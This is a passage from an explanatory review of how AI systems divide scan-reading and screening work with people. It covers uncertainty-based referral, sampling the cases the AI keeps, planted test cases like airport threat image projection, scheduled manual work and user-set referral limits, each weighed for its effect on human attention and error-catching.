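| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15, 0.00, −0.20 | −0.05 |

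The AI refers two scans to the reader. Referring a third, an easy case that the AI reads better than the reader does, would make the reader less accurate on the other two.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Kaza and colleagues tested their rule with people. Participants watched a simulated radar screen and followed a decision tree to classify objects as hostile or not, in two-minute rounds. The first experiment measured people's accuracy with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to classify. The second used these measurements to compare the new rule with one that always referred seven randomly chosen objects. Each of the 14 people included in the analysis worked through 12 batches of 30 objects under each rule. The new rule led to a significantly lower total cost of errors.

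The comparison shows that choosing cases by their uncertainty helps, but not that varying the workload does. A fairer comparison would have used a rule that also chose cases by uncertainty but kept their number constant. In the researchers' computer simulations, such a rule did almost as well as the full rule. They point out that a varying workload can itself cause stress and fatigue, so the constant version might be better in practice.

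The experiment also provides little evidence about vigilance. Participants could rest between rounds so that fatigue would not affect the results. A simple model, in which people spend 12 seconds on each object and the computer guesses any left over, roughly reproduced their accuracy, so accuracy fell at high workloads largely because people ran out of time. Kaza and colleagues also excluded 10 of the 28 participants in the first experiment for completing too few objects, and workload mattered a great deal for these people.

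The method lets the designer choose the range of permitted workloads, which could help against boredom. Excluding very low workloads ensures that every batch contains some work for the person. As long as the batches are short, this controls the gaps between the person's tasks better than FALCON's limit on a whole session.

### The missing estimate of the person

None of these rules measures attention directly. FALCON counts cases, Kaza and colleagues' rule depends on workload, and Mou and colleagues' system uses the pattern and record of the person's answers. Conklin and colleagues' submarine proposal would estimate the technician's load from the surroundings.

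This gap is common in research on adaptive AI. Of the 50 works in Moghaddam and Alipour's review, 10 model uncertainty about the person, and these mostly rely on broad personal traits, questionnaires or how often people follow the AI's advice. They rarely estimate the person's state from moment to moment, although other works in the review use sensors that could supply the data. Only 11 of the 50 observed people beyond a single episode. The reviewers chose works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so these counts don't estimate proportions in the whole field.

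Moghaddam and Alipour recommend that systems estimate engagement, workload and competence, and attach a calibrated uncertainty to each estimate, as they already do for the AI's predictions. This would at least show when a system is guessing that a reader is tired. However, reliable estimates may be hard to get, as Ficarella and colleagues' eye-tracking classifier showed.

### Checking a sample of retained cases

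If attention is hard to measure, designers can keep people involved by giving them extra work regardless of how attentive they are. The simplest way is to send them a random sample of the cases the AI would otherwise decide alone.

In the earlier example, the AI kept 800 of 1,000 cases and got ten of them wrong. A 10 percent sample of the kept cases is 80 scans, which take 40 minutes to read at two a minute. The sample contains one error on average, and there is about a one-in-three chance that it contains none. An ideal reader who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and who knows that the AI kept these scans, would catch only about one in eight of the AI's errors in them.

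The clinic could mix the sample, unmarked, with the 200 referred scans. The same reader would then catch about 55 percent of the errors in the sample, because errors are more common in the combined list and the reader would report one on weaker evidence. But the reader would catch about 22 of the 40 errors among the referred scans instead of 25, because they would no longer know which scans the AI was uncertain about. The clinic would find two or three fewer errors in total while doing 40 percent more reading.

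Sampling is therefore better for estimating how many errors the AI makes than for finding them. It may also keep the reader familiar with ordinary scans, although there seems to be no direct test of this in uncertainty-based referral. Conklin and colleagues argue that compulsory reviews would also stop people from treating the automation's reliability as constant. It isn't obvious why reviews would do this, since checking more of the AI's decisions doesn't change how often it is wrong.

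People may also approve a sampled case without examining it properly, so requiring a review doesn't guarantee attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way that was easy to overlook. Participants were often very confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some made only general checks that couldn't reveal the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

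### Planted cases with known answers

Many airports use a more demanding version of this idea, called threat image projection. Because real bombs almost never appear in passengers' bags, the system occasionally inserts a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real bag. The security officer learns immediately whether they caught it, and the system records each officer's detection rate. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

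Planted cases make targets more common, and their correct answers are known in advance. A clinic could therefore sound a tone after each miss, as in Freeman's experiment, or return manual work when performance lapses, as in the 1996 flight simulation. It could also give Mou and colleagues' system immediate feedback.

Caruso and colleagues linked feedback to greater caution, but most of that feedback confirmed that no target was present. Airport officers get feedback on the planted threats, so it reminds them that threats do appear.

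Suppose a clinic adds 40 old scans on which an AI confidently missed a cancer to the 800 retained ones. Errors then make up 6 percent of the list instead of 1.25 percent. If the ideal reader can't recognise the planted scans and treats them as seriously as real ones, the reader would catch three or four of the ten real errors instead of one, but would also raise about seven false alarms instead of fewer than one. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if a missed cancer is much worse than a false recall, but looking at all 840 scans uses up most of the reading time that the AI was meant to save.

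The planted cases have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate the realism of 600 planted images from a European airport. About a third showed a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers who learned to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding real threats.

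But the effect on detection seems to be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other officers search the same images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not detectably easier to find. They estimate that without the odd angles, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8 percent of planted threats instead of 11.7 percent.

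Both studies concern how realistic the images are. They don't show whether planted threats keep officers attentive through a shift or help them find real ones, which are too rare to count. Becker and colleagues' extra search trials mainly helped with the kind of target that appeared more often in them. A clinic would therefore need to plant the kinds of cancer its AI confidently misses, and it may not know what those are. It would also have to reveal each planted scan as soon as the reader had decided, so that no one tried to recall a patient unnecessarily.

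### Returning a task on a schedule

Designers can also hand a whole task back to the person from time to time. In the 1996 flight simulation, ten minutes of manual control helped people catch the automation's later failures. This is the strongest evidence for any of the designs that add work. In a clinic, judging ordinary scans without the AI for ten minutes in every 90 would take about 11 percent of the reader's time.

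A schedule has the advantage of being predictable. Cabrall and colleagues describe a driving-simulator study in which the car returned control either at fixed intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. Drivers controlled the car better with fixed intervals, even though the other trigger responded to their attention. Drivers may be least ready to take over when they have just looked away.

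Returning the task to people very often has drawbacks. In another experiment from the same survey, the task switched between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but reported a higher workload, and the researchers concluded that excessively short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks. Scan readers wouldn't switch nearly as often, but the best interval for them is unknown.

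Cabrall and colleagues also consider the more radical option of not asking people to supervise automation at all. Fewer than about 5 percent of the studies they surveyed recommended this, while around half recommended reducing the amount of supervision. Some driving researchers argue that a person should either drive or be a passenger. Similarly, a clinic would let the AI decide the retained scans with no reader answerable for them. In the example, this means accepting ten unexamined errors in every 1,000 scans.

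### Letting the user set the limits

Mixed designs combine adaptive and adaptable allocation. The user sets a policy, such as a confidence threshold or a maximum number of referrals per hour, and the system assigns individual cases within it. FALCON's workload limits could become controls on a reader's screen, as could the range of permitted workloads from Kaza and colleagues.

This approach resembles the delegation interfaces that researchers have designed for military drones. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) compares the person to a supervisor who gives a subordinate high-level instructions in a language both can use. The instructions can state a goal, a plan, priorities, or something the machine must not do. For example, a reader might tell the AI never to clear a woman's first scan on its own and to send no more than 40 doubtful scans an hour.

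de Visser, Kidwell and colleagues (2013), in *Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface*, tested one such system for controlling several unmanned vehicles. It used a shared model of the team in which both the person and the machine could take the initiative. Participants accurately remembered who was responsible for what, and their trust matched the automation well. This suggests that a mixed design need not confuse people about who has which task, a problem that Montgomery found when a computer made the switches. But the study set out to assess understanding and trust, so it offers no evidence that people would notice rare errors after hours of work.

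In a mixed design, the system chooses which cases to delegate and the person decides only how much work to take on, so each does what it is better at. Fügener and colleagues' participants were poor at choosing which photographs to delegate. But a person can allow for a bad night's sleep, which the rule doesn't account for. Setting a limit once also takes far less effort than pressing a button every ten seconds, as Bailey and colleagues' students had to do.

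People may still set the limit badly. Suppose a reader cuts referrals from 200 to 100, and the less doubtful half, which the AI now keeps, contains 12 of the 40 errors. The AI's unreviewed errors would rise from 10 to 22, and the reader would see no sign of this on the screen. The control should therefore show the expected number of errors beside each setting, and the clinic should set a minimum number of referrals.

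People seldom change a level of automation once they have chosen it, so a limit set at nine in the morning would probably still apply at four in the afternoon. The system could ask the reader to confirm or change the limit after each break, much as a tone prompted people to switch in Montgomery's experiment. Such prompts seem worth testing in longer sessions.
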